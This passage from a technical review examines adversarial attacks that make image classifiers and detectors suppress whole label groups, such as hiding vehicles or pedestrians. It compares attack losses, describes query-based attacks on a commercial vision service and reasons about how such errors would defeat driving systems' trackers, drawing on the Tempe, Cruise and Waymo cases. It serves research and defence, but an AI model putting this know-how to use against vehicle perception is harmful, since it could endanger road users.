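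The patch objective of Hoory and colleagues also avoids the conflict by adding up the class scores rather than their logarithms. For a single box with softmax probabilities, lowering $\sum_{i \in C} p_i$ gives the gradient above multiplied by 0.95, so it moves the image in the same direction. If the objective had instead summed the cross-entropies of car, bus and truck, the pattern on the screens might well have made the detector more certain of the car.

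Other losses work on logits and don't shrink in this way. They build on a margin from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the logit of the true one. For a group, let $k$ be the label outside $C$ with the highest logit. Kumano and colleagues extend the margin in several ways, including these:

$$\begin{aligned} L_{\text{max}} &= z_k - \max_{i \in C} z_i \\ L_{\text{sum}} &= z_k - \sum_{i \in C} z_i \\ L_{\text{LSE}} &= z_k - \ln \sum_{i \in C} e^{z_i} \\ L_{\text{weighted}} &= p_k z_k - \sum_{i \in C} p_i z_i \end{aligned}$$

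All four objectives raise only one label outside the group, because making the image look like both a person and a cake has no benefit. They differ in how they lower the labels in the group. The next table gives the push on each logit for the same image. The logit of cake is set to 0, which makes the others 4.09 for car, 3.22 for truck, 2.30 for bus and 1.39 for person.

| Loss | car | truck | bus | person | cake |
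|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Summed cross-entropy | +0.80 | −0.25 | −0.70 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Total group probability | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Maximum margin | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Sum margin | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp margin | −0.63 | −0.26 | −0.11 | +1 | 0 |
| Weighted margin | −0.99 | −0.20 | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.03 |

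These are pushes on the logits. The attack can only change pixels, and one pixel usually affects several logits, so the logits won't move by exactly these amounts.

The maximum margin acts on one vehicle label at a time. It lowers the car logit until the truck logit is higher, then lowers the truck logit, which may let the car logit rise again. The log-sum-exp margin lowers all three vehicle logits at once, in proportion to their probabilities. It equals $\ln(p_k / \sum_{i \in C} p_i)$, so when it rises above zero, the outside label is more probable than the whole group combined, which is more than the attack needs.

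The sum margin also has a weakness, because an attack can raise it a long way by lowering the logits of labels that the classifier would not have predicted anyway. If the bus logit falls from 2.30 to −10, the vehicle logits add up to −2.69, well below the 1.39 for person, yet the output is still "car". Shamsabadi and colleagues prevent this with a version of the loss that counts negative logits as zero. Once the bus logit is below zero, it adds nothing to the sum, which stays at 7.31 until the car or truck logit falls.

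The FilterFool attack moved 99.9% to 100% of images out of the group on ResNet50, depending on the filter it imitated. This is higher than the 96.9% for the least likely label, but the comparison can't show how much of the success comes from the loss, because the two attacks worked under different limits. FilterFool can change pixels as much as a photo filter would and can run for 3,000 iterations. One of the filters, which sharpens detail, also changed the label on 29% of images without an attack.

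### How the losses compare in practice

Kumano and colleagues tested all their losses with the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, and stopped each attack as soon as the predicted label left the group. The table shows group accuracy after the attack, so lower values mean a more successful attack.

| Loss | CIFAR-100, ordinary, 1 step | CIFAR-100, ordinary, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained, 100 steps | ImageNet, adversarially trained, 100 steps |
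|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | – | 30.1% | 43.1% | 26.1% |
| Summed cross-entropy | 75.9% | 77.2% | 72.1% | 37.2% |
| Total group probability | 21.6% | 6.61% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| Maximum margin | 17.3% | 0% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Sum margin | 19.5% | 0% | 35.4% | 29.0% |
| Log-sum-exp margin | 16.3% | 0% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Weighted margin | 24.6% | 0% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

The results for summed cross-entropy fit the gradient calculation. Increasing the attack from one step to 100 didn't make it more effective against the ordinary classifier, as one would expect if the steps point the wrong way. The loss does less badly on ImageNet, where many groups contain only one label and the loss for those labels is ordinary cross-entropy.

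The total group probability left 6.61% on the ordinary classifier, while all four margins left none. A likely explanation is that when the classifier gives the group a probability near 1, the gradient can be so small that rounding errors change its sign. Small gradients alone shouldn't cause the gap, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The wider results support this explanation. On the same classifier, every other loss that uses only probabilities also left at least 4.98% after 100 steps, while every loss built on plain or weighted logit margins left at most 0.03%. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident, and on those the total probability did about as well as the margins.

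Kumano and colleagues also blame vanishing gradients for the failure of another loss, which left 38.7%. This loss adds up the logits in each group and applies softmax to the sums. In the five-label example, with person and cake as groups of their own, it gives the vehicles a probability of 0.9997 instead of 0.95, so the gradient is far smaller. The loss also has the same weakness as the sum margin, because a large drop in the bus logit can satisfy it.

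Kumano and colleagues attribute the maximum margin's weaker result to oscillation between labels in the group. They didn't track the labels during the attack, and the scores only partly support this explanation. The log-sum-exp margin always acts on all the labels in the group, so it shouldn't oscillate in the same way. Yet it improved on the maximum margin by just 0.4 points on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier and did no better on ImageNet. Applying the probability weights to the maximum margin instead of the sum left 21.9% on ImageNet, almost the same as the best loss. On that dataset, the weighting seems to matter more than whether the attack handles the labels together or one at a time.

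The weighted margin left 26.3% accuracy on the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier and took about a minute, while the full targeted search left 25.4% and took 138 minutes. On ImageNet, the weighted margin left 21.7% in two minutes, and the targeted search left 20.6% in more than 25 hours. Besides its choice of labels, the targeted search had the advantage of up to 95 random starts per image on CIFAR-100, while the untargeted attack had one. Giving the untargeted attack five or ten starts would still take only minutes and might close some of the gap, but Kumano and colleagues didn't test this.

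All of these results come from small digital changes to single images, on classifiers from 2022 or earlier. They show that summed cross-entropy is a bad choice wherever labels compete through softmax, but they give much less evidence about which of the good losses would work best for a patch.

### Models that give several labels at once

A multi-label classifier gives a separate yes or no for each label, so a street photo can get "vehicle", "car", "person" and "road" together. It computes each label's probability from that label's logit alone, and the probabilities needn't add up to one.

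In a multi-label classifier, the terms of the summed cross-entropy don't conflict in this way, because raising $-\ln p_{\text{truck}}$ lowers only the truck logit and doesn't directly raise the car logit. Kumano and colleagues suggest that their findings also apply to attacks on multi-label classifiers, but the finding about this conflict does not. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, tested an attack that simply raises the summed cross-entropy of the labels being attacked. On PASCAL VOC, it changed both chosen labels on 99.8% to 100% of images, depending on the classifier.

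An attack may remove "car" but leave "motor vehicle" in place, although the picture contains no other motor vehicle, and this contradiction can reveal the attack. The attack may also remove "person", which the attacker never meant to change. In one example from Mahmood and Elhamifar, an attack on "bicycle" left "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" in place at smaller perturbation limits and removed "person" at larger ones.

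Their method first works out which labels have to change together. It uses a graph that links each label to broader and narrower ones, drawn from WordNet or from the dataset's own hierarchy. Starting from the label the attacker wants to remove, it applies two rules:

- going down the graph, it also removes every narrower label that is present, unless that label has another broader label that remains;
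- going up the graph, it also removes the broader label, unless another narrower label under it remains.

Suppose a photo contains a car and a bicycle, and the attacker wants to remove the label "car". In the PASCAL VOC graph, "car" and "motorbike" come under "motor vehicle", which comes under "wheeled vehicle" along with "bicycle". The attacker must also remove "motor vehicle" because the photo has no motorbike, but "wheeled vehicle" stays because of the bicycle. If the attacker starts from "vehicle" instead, the downward rule removes the labels for every kind of vehicle in the photo, which is group-level suppression.

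The second part of the method keeps the remaining labels fixed. Simply adding a second loss that penalises changes to them creates a conflict, because labels that often appear together share features. Removing one tends to remove the other, so the two losses pull the image in nearly opposite directions. (The paper's formulas imply a positive correlation between the gradients in this case, but it reports a negative one, so its measurements probably reverse the sign of one loss.) The problem grows with the number of labels, and Open Images, a large photo dataset, has 9,600.

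Mahmood and Elhamifar instead remove the part of each step that would affect the other labels. Let $\nu$ be the sign of the gradient for the labels to be changed, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on all the others. The step is

$$e = \epsilon \, \frac{P\nu}{\lVert P\nu \rVert_\infty}, \qquad P = I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}$$

The matrix $P$ takes out whatever lies along $g$. The division then scales the step so that its largest pixel change equals $\epsilon$.

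In an invented example, an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (1, 3) for the target labels and (2, 1) for the others. With $\epsilon$ set to 1, an ordinary step of (1, 1) raises the loss on the target labels by 4 but also raises the loss on the others by 3. The projected step, (−0.5, 1), raises the target loss by 2.5 and leaves the other loss unchanged. This calculation is exact only for very small steps, so the attack recomputes the gradients at each step. When the two goals conflict less strongly, the attack scales both gradients to the same length and combines them, which keeps thousands of other labels from outweighing the few targets.

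In the main tests, success meant that all the chosen labels changed, and consistent success meant that the full set of labels also agreed with the graph. The results are for a classifier called ML-GCN, with one chosen label and a limit of 0.01 on changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC, success | PASCAL VOC, consistent | NUS-WIDE, success | NUS-WIDE, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
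| Target labels only | 100% | 75.5% | 99.7% | 43.5% |
| With a loss to fix all other labels | 99.9% | 68.9% | 96.4% | 27.4% |
| Graph and projection | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.8% |

The attack leads in consistency partly because the test uses the same graph as the attack, and the other attacks had no access to that graph. A fairer comparison gives the graph to every version. Mahmood and Elhamifar did this in *Supplementary Material* on Open Images, with a larger limit of 0.05 and five chosen labels.

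| Version, all with the graph | Success | Consistent success | Unrelated labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection for other labels | 98.1% | 82.1% | 0.88% |
| Two losses added together | 10.1% | 8.8% | 0.02% |
| Projection | 96.5% | 82.0% | 0.06% |

The first and last rows have almost the same consistent success, so that success comes from the graph. The projection reduces changes to unrelated labels from 0.88% to 0.06%, or from about 84 to about six per image with 9,600 labels. Adding the two losses protects the other labels mainly because the attack seldom succeeds. With only one chosen label, this method still reached 90.9% consistent success, so the conflict between the losses becomes serious only as the attacker tries to change more labels.

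### Checking the output instead of designing a loss

An attacker who sees only the labels has no gradient to correct. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used a search that needs only a yes or no on whether each attempt meets the attacker's condition. It starts from an image that already does. At each stage it tries a random sideways change and a small step towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the condition still holds.

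The condition can be any test of the output, including a list of forbidden words. Brunner and colleagues used this against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose full list of labels they didn't know. In one attack, they wanted the service to label a photo of a person as a bear. The top label had to contain the word "bear", and none of the labels could contain "face", "facial expression", "skin" or "person". After 346 queries, the service returned only "bear", "carnivore" and "grizzly bear".

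The other attack is closer to the car patch because it had no target label. It aimed to make the service overlook pedestrians in a street scene, so "pedestrian" and related labels such as "person", "walking", "head" and "clothes" all had to be absent. The original photo's top label was "pedestrian", at 91%. After 1,000 queries, none of the forbidden labels remained, and the service listed "vehicle", "car" and "fun".

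These are only two images, with no success rate, and Brunner and colleagues describe the change to the first as still visible. In their test on 1,000 ImageNet images, their search reached a specific target label within 15,000 queries for 85% of the images, compared with 33% for the earlier version it builds on. It did so by favouring smooth noise patterns, concentrating on areas where the current image and the original still differed, and using gradients from a substitute model. That test used one target label per image, so it doesn't show how much harder a list of forbidden words makes the search.

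Like any hand-picked set, a word list can miss related labels, such as "jeans" for a pedestrian, and a simple text search for "bear" would also match "beard". For a vision-language model that answers in free text, an attacker could replace the list with a second model that checks whether the answer still mentions a vehicle. The search would then keep any image that the second model wrongly counted as a success, so the answers would need an independent check to measure the success rate.

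## What a wrong label does inside a driving system

The attacks described so far succeed or fail on a model's output. The argument for suppressing related labels also depends on what a vehicle does with that output, and it rests on three premises:

1. A driving system treats related labels alike, so little changes when it takes a car for a truck.
2. An unrelated label, or no detection, does more harm than a related one.
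3. The error lasts long enough to affect how the vehicle drives.

If related labels change how the vehicle drives, an ordinary patch that makes the classifier label a car as a truck may already be dangerous, and an attacker gains less by avoiding related labels. If an unrelated label is no more dangerous than a related one, the attacker gains nothing from the extra effort. If the error ends before the vehicle has to brake, neither kind of patch matters much.

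### From a label to the brakes

A detector usually processes each camera frame separately, but a driving system must predict where objects will be a few seconds later. A tracker therefore links detections in successive frames that probably show the same object, and calculates the object's speed and heading. A prediction stage estimates the object's future path, and a planner then sets the vehicle's speed and steering angle to avoid the object.

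How much the label matters at each stage depends on the design. One test system, built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, is unusually well documented because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash and described how the software worked. The system was driving a Volvo SUV, with a human operator behind the wheel, when the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

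The system combined data from lidar, radar and eleven cameras. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then gave most objects a goal, which was a guess at where something of that kind would be heading. The system generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, which recorded its earlier positions.

| Label and place | Goal | Predicted path |
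|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Usually to follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for the tracking history |
| Bicycle in a traffic lane | Could be to follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for the tracking history |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | Possibly across the road, if the label stayed the same long enough to show the person's speed |
| Other | None | None, because the system treated the object as static |

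The system changed its plan if an object's predicted path crossed the SUV's. It considered an object labeled "other" a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the SUV's path. When an object's label changed, the system also stopped using that object's tracking history. A wrong label could therefore give the object the wrong goal and leave the system without evidence of how it had been moving.

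### Premise one: related labels lead to the same driving

Hoory and colleagues claim only that a wrong but related label does little harm "in some cases". Ma and colleagues write that mistaking a bus for a pickup truck has very little impact on the task. Neither group tested its claim on a driving system.

The Uber system supports this view. The NTSB lists only one label for vehicles, so the prediction stage had no separate goals for cars and trucks. But such a system also has little need for a semantic patch. If the detector itself has a single vehicle label, an attack can't change a car's label to truck.

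A semantic patch is useful against a different design, in which the detector distinguishes cars, buses and trucks and a later stage merges them into one class. An ordinary patch may change "car" to "truck", and the merging step then cancels the error. The premise is true of both designs, but an attacker has a reason to change the objective only when the labels are merged after detection.

The premise is also about autonomous cars, whereas Hoory and colleagues envisioned their screens hiding vehicles from drones and speed cameras. A drone programmed to follow a car might stop following it once the label changes to "truck", so a related label could be enough for that attacker.

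Other systems may keep the labels separate and use them. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, and one way to estimate it is to assume a typical real height $H$ for each label and compare it with the object's height $h$ in the image:

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the system assumes that cars are 1.5 metres tall and trucks are 3 metres tall. If a car is 50 pixels tall in the image, the system estimates that it is 30 metres away. If the detector labels the car a truck, the estimate doubles to 60 metres.

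Suppose the vehicle with the camera is approaching this parked car at 15 metres per second. Stopping in 30 metres takes a steady deceleration of $15^2/(2 \times 30)$, or 3.75 m/s². A planner using an estimate of 60 metres would brake half as hard, and the vehicle would hit the car.

The mistake can cancel out if the planner works with time instead of distance. The time to a collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. When both come from the formula above, it equals

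$$\tau = \frac{h}{\dot{h}}$$

where $\dot{h}$ is how fast the object's image grows. The assumed height has dropped out. In the example the truck label doubles both the distance and the apparent closing speed, and the time stays at two seconds. Lidar and radar also measure distance without needing a label. Confusing a car with a truck is therefore a serious mistake for one way of using a camera and a minor one for others.

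### Vehicles with their own movements and rules

Some vehicles move in unusual ways, and special traffic laws apply to others. Two companies have had to recall driving software because of how it behaved around buses. In both cases the system was responding to the type of vehicle in front of it, though neither case involved an attack.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car had moderate damage and nobody was hurt, according to Claims Journal (2023). Cruise explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a form that manufacturers submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The fault needed a particular sequence of events:

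- the system perceived both the front and the rear section of the bus;
- the bus moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one;
- within a few seconds, the bus slowed down close to the car.

The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would keep moving with it. The car started to slow down too late to avoid the bus. Cruise traced the fault to a January 2023 software release and updated its vehicles two days after the collision, and the recall covered 300 of them.

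According to Cruise, the system perceived both sections of the bus but mispredicted their movement, so the error was not in labelling. The case still counts against the first premise, because the software evidently predicted an articulated vehicle's movement from the relation between its two sections, and this special treatment caused the error. If the system had treated the rear section as an ordinary van, it might have braked sooner, since that section was in full view and slowing down.

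Waymo's recall concerned school buses. In many places, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car halted, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

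Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on to clear the way.

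According to Waymo, two rules for buses came into conflict and the software followed the wrong one. Waymo doesn't attribute the fault to a wrong label either. If anything, its explanation implies that the software had identified the type of vehicle correctly, since a truck would not normally get priority. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions, and it finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025.

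These are the company's own findings, and they probably don't explain everything. A week after the fix, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By the time the NTSB opened its own inquiry, Waymo cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

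NHTSA later opened a review of the recall itself, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it was examining happened after November 2025. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

In one of the later incidents, a person gave the wrong answer about a bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an encounter in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five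 cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

The question combined the type of vehicle with the state of its lights, so it is unclear from the agent's "No" which one was wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Still, the wording of the question shows that the answer "school bus" changes what the car does next. An attack that made a detector label a stopped school bus as a truck could remove the reason to wait, even though both labels are vehicles and the result would count as a failed semantic patch attack.

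The car in the patch study is an easier case. No special traffic law applies to an ordinary parked car, and an approaching vehicle has to avoid it whether it is a car or a truck. For that car, the first premise is reasonable if the system doesn't use the label to estimate the car's distance. The premise is much weaker when applied to all vehicles.

### Premise two: an unrelated label is worse

The patch study counts an attack as successful if a car is labelled as a cake, boat, person or traffic light, or is missed. These errors could affect a planner's decisions in very different ways.

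"Cake" is the hardest label to interpret, because driving software has no use for it. Anyone who built a detector with COCO's labels into a car would have to decide how to handle labels for things that don't belong on a road. The software could ignore such a detection, reject it after checking whether the label fits the scene, or keep it as an unknown object. Ignoring the detection would remove a reason to brake that the car would still have if it kept an unknown object in its lane.

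The next table lists the possibilities for a car ahead in the same lane, using the Uber system's rules where they apply. It is a thought experiment that assumes the camera is the only source of information.

| Detector's output | If the car is parked | If the car is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | The system brakes | The system expects it to follow the lane |
| Person | The system brakes, perhaps earlier or harder | The path depends on the observed speed, which is far too high for a person |
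| Traffic light | The system may take it for roadside equipment and not brake | The system may take it for something fixed |
| Cake, kept as "other" | The system brakes or steers around it | The system expects it to stay still and may brake for no reason |
| Cake, ignored | No reaction | No reaction |
| No detection | No reaction | No reaction |

"Person" may be the safest of the wrong labels. A vehicle that mistakes a parked car for a pedestrian has at least as much reason to stop as one that mistakes it for a truck. An attacker who wants a collision would prefer a missed car or a label that the software ignores, but the semantic objective scores all of these results equally. The 72% success rate therefore doesn't measure the share of frames in which a driving system would have been in danger.

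Ma and colleagues contrast confusing a bus with a pickup truck, which they treat as harmless, with mistaking a traffic sign for a pedestrian, which they call a major security threat. Seeing a pedestrian who isn't there would probably make a car slow down, which can cause a rear-end collision. Missing the sign may also be dangerous if it is a stop sign. But the harm depends on what the sign required and whether anyone is behind the car, and we can't learn either from the distance in meaning between "sign" and "pedestrian".

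### Changing labels in Tempe

In the Tempe crash, wrong labels contributed to a wrong prediction. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane road where there was no crosswalk. The SUV that hit her was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), and its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB used the system's log to reconstruct what happened next.

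| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
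| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The label "pedestrian" never appears in the sequence. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions. It then usually treated her as stationary until the same label had come up at least twice. When a label did last, the prediction was wrong for a different reason: the system predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, but she was crossing the road.

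The SUV was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. The system's own limits allowed a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres, so the SUV could have stopped in time if it had started braking no later than roughly 2.3 seconds before the impact. The system lost the time between those two points because it treated the woman as standing still or moving along the neighbouring lane.

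The system did not predict that the woman would be in the SUV's way until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her by steering. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

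The labels were only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. On its page about the case, the NTSB also lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim, and the revision included many other changes, so it doesn't show how much the lost history alone mattered.

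The crash supports the second premise of the argument about related labels, because it shows that a wrong label can leave a system unprepared for an object that its sensors have found. But it also counts against the argument, because the system erased the object's history whenever the label changed, however close in meaning the new label was to the old one. Some of these changes were between "vehicle" and "bicycle", which COCO puts in the same group.

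This would matter for an ordinary patch too. If a detector had separate labels for cars and trucks and fed a tracker that followed Uber's old rule, a patch that made a car's label flicker between "car" and "truck" would repeatedly erase the car's history. The system would keep losing track of the car's speed, even though the patch's group-level success would be zero in every frame. A patch that produced a steady "cake" label would count as a complete success but would erase the history only once.

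### Obstacles without a label

One reply to the second premise is that a car can avoid hitting something without identifying it. Lidar and radar detect a large metal object and measure its distance. A system can also divide the space around it into small cells and estimate which ones are occupied, without naming what fills them. If another car carries a screen showing a strange pattern, the pattern may change the label assigned from the camera image, but lidar and radar can still detect that car.

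The Tempe crash supports part of this reply. Radar and lidar detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her until the end. With 1.5 seconds left, the system classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and planned a route around her. A car parked in the middle of the lane would have been in the SUV's path from the start. Under the same rules, the system would have treated it as an obstacle even if it was labeled "other", so a patch that only changed the label would probably have achieved little.

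The reply is weaker for objects that aren't in the way yet, because knowing which space is occupied now isn't enough to predict which space will be occupied in two seconds. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a separate and more technical account of the crash, notes that the software couldn't determine the woman's speed when lidar first detected her as an unknown object. A system can avoid this by tracking the occupied cells themselves over time, so that it keeps its speed estimate when the label changes.

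The Cruise collision shows that detecting an obstacle is not enough to avoid hitting it. The system had detected the rear of the bus directly ahead, but the car hit it because the prediction stage had estimated that the space would soon be empty. A planner that gives current measurements more weight than predictions would be safer here, though it would also brake more often for vehicles that are about to move off.

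Lidar can be attacked too. Yan and Yin list lidar perception and trajectory prediction among the driving tasks that adversarial examples threaten, and Lehner and colleagues show that shifting lidar points can cause mislabelling. But an attacker would need a change that works on both sensors, and the pattern on a screen is designed only for the camera. A vehicle that relies entirely on cameras lacks this protection. It may estimate occupied space from the same images that contain the patch, and a patch that changes the label may or may not also disturb that estimate.

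### Premise three: the error lasts

A single wrong frame rarely matters. Hoory and colleagues cut their training video into 20 frames per second, so one frame covers a twentieth of a second. Also, if the detector misses a car that the tracker has followed for a while, the tracker estimates where the car should be. It drops the car only after a set number of misses in a row.

Take a tracker that drops an object after ten misses, or half a second. The semantic patches with the combined loss succeeded in 72% of frames. If every frame were an independent draw, and every success counted as a miss, the probability that ten given frames all fail would be

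$$0.72^{10} \approx 0.037$$

or about 3.7%. This looks reassuring, but it applies to one particular set of ten frames. A vehicle that follows the car for longer gives the patch many chances to produce such a run.

| Time in view | Frames | Probability of at least one run of ten misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 10 | 3.7% |
| 1 second | 20 | 14% |
| 3 seconds | 60 | 47% |
| 5 seconds | 100 | 67% |

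The average wait for the first run is about 92 frames, or 4.6 seconds. So even if the frames are independent, a patch that works on 72% of frames would often make this tracker lose the car.

Successive frames show almost the same view in the same light, with the same pattern on the screen, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. Successes that depend on the angle therefore come in long stretches. In an early filmed test, Hoory and colleagues saw the attack fail almost every time at wide angles, while most of its successes came in the middle of the camera's route, where most of the car's back was visible.

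In a simple model where the overall success rate is 72% and a success follows a success with probability $a$, the probability of ten successes in a row is $0.72 \times a^9$.

| Probability that a success follows a success | Average length of a run | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 (independent frames) | 3.6 frames | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 10 frames | 28% |
| 0.95 | 20 frames | 45% |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 66% |

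The same success rate can also occur without long runs of missed frames. If the detector finds the car in every third or fourth frame, the rate can still be 72%, and the tracker never gets near ten misses in a row. Hoory and colleagues report the rate but not how long the runs were, which they could have counted from the same footage.

The calculation also assumes that the system is already tracking the car. A vehicle that comes up behind a parked car with a patch on it has no earlier detections of the car without the patch. Many trackers accept a new object only after several detections, so that a single false alarm doesn't cause braking. If this tracker requires three detections in a row, and each frame has an independent 28% chance of producing one, the average wait is about 62 frames, or 3.1 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle covers 62 metres in that time. An attack may therefore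 prevent a new track even if it is too weak to end an existing one.

All of these figures count a wrong label as a miss, but whether it acts as one depends on how the tracker matches detections. Some trackers match by position alone, so they would attach a box labeled "cake" to the car's existing track, and the track would survive. The combined-loss patches, which seem to work mainly by changing the label, might not interrupt such a track.

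The system would then have to choose a label for the track, perhaps by taking the most frequent one over the last ten frames. Suppose the detector reports car three times, cake, boat and person twice each, and traffic light once. The attack has succeeded in 70% of the frames, but "car" is still the most frequent label. To change the outcome, a patch would need to produce a single wrong label more often than "car". A targeted attack is optimized to produce a single wrong label, unlike an attack with the semantic objective, so it may do better against a system that combines frames, even if it succeeds in fewer of them.

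Even a brief labeling error can cause harm if the tracker accepts only detections with a matching label or discards an object's history when its label changes. In the Tempe crash, the label changed several times in just over a second, and each change disrupted tracking. A patch with inconsistent results could therefore disrupt such a tracker more than one that always produces the same wrong label.

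How long an error must last also depends on when the vehicle has to brake. In the Tempe example, the SUV had about 1.6 seconds, or 32 frames at 20 frames per second, between the point 74 metres away and the last moment it could still stop. If one correct frame were enough to start the brakes, an attack would have to succeed in all 32. The probability of this is about 0.003% if the frames are independent, and 53% in the model where a success follows a success 99% of the time. Most of the uncertainty about the third premise comes from not knowing how strongly success in one frame predicts success in the next.

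Distance is also a problem, because Hoory and colleagues kept the camera four metres from the car. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle needs about 42 metres to stop within the limits of the Uber system, so a patch would have to work from at least that far away. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a 32-inch screen about 0.7 metres wide spans about 177 pixels at four metres but only 17 at 42 metres, where much of the pattern's detail would be lost. The 72% was measured at a distance where a fast-moving vehicle could no longer avoid the car, although it could be relevant to a vehicle that is parking or crawling through traffic.

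Hoory and colleagues scored the detector's output on recorded frames, without a tracker or a planner, so the camera followed the same route whatever the detector reported. A closed-loop test would add a tracker and a planner and let their decisions control a vehicle, in a simulator or on a test track. This matters for the third premise because the vehicle's reactions would change what the camera records next. If the system brakes slightly after one correct detection, the vehicle approaches more slowly, and the detector gets more frames in which to find the car again than if it had missed the car early on and the vehicle had kept its speed.

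## Defences that protect the boundary between groups

A suppression attack has to push an image across the boundary between its own group and all the other labels. A defender can train or build the model so that crossing this boundary takes a larger change to the image. A defender can also check whether the model's labels make sense together, to catch attacks that still get through.

### Separate networks for groups and labels

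Ma and colleagues designed a two-level classifier to strengthen the boundary between groups. It multiplies a group probability from one network by a fine-label probability from another. They train each network separately on attacked images, so the group network can specialize in telling groups apart.

For CIFAR-100, this split design takes 21 networks, one to choose the group and one for each of the 20 groups to choose the label within it. The table compares it with a single network under two kinds of adversarial training. One uses PGD examples, and the other, TRADES, penalises differences between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Both attacks use 200 steps and a limit of 8/255, and the exhaustive attack tries every label outside the group.

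| Training | Design | Fine accuracy, clean | Group accuracy, clean | Group accuracy, untargeted PGD | Group accuracy, exhaustive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | single | 58.6% | 69.8% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| PGD examples | split | 48.5% | 66.2% | 29.9% | 24.4% |
| TRADES | single | 57.1% | 67.7% | 41.3% | 28.8% |
| TRADES | split | 46.6% | 62.5% | 32.4% | 28.9% |

An attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, so the best estimates are the lowest scores, which come from the exhaustive attack. Ma and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 images, so the gains of 0.4 and 0.1 points amount to four images and one image. They call the improvement significant, but the sampling error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the CIFAR-100 results don't show that the split design helps.

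The split design lowered fine-label accuracy on clean images by about ten points with both kinds of training, probably because each fine-label network learns only from the images in its own group, a twentieth of the data. The design also has about 103 million parameters, four times as many as the single network.

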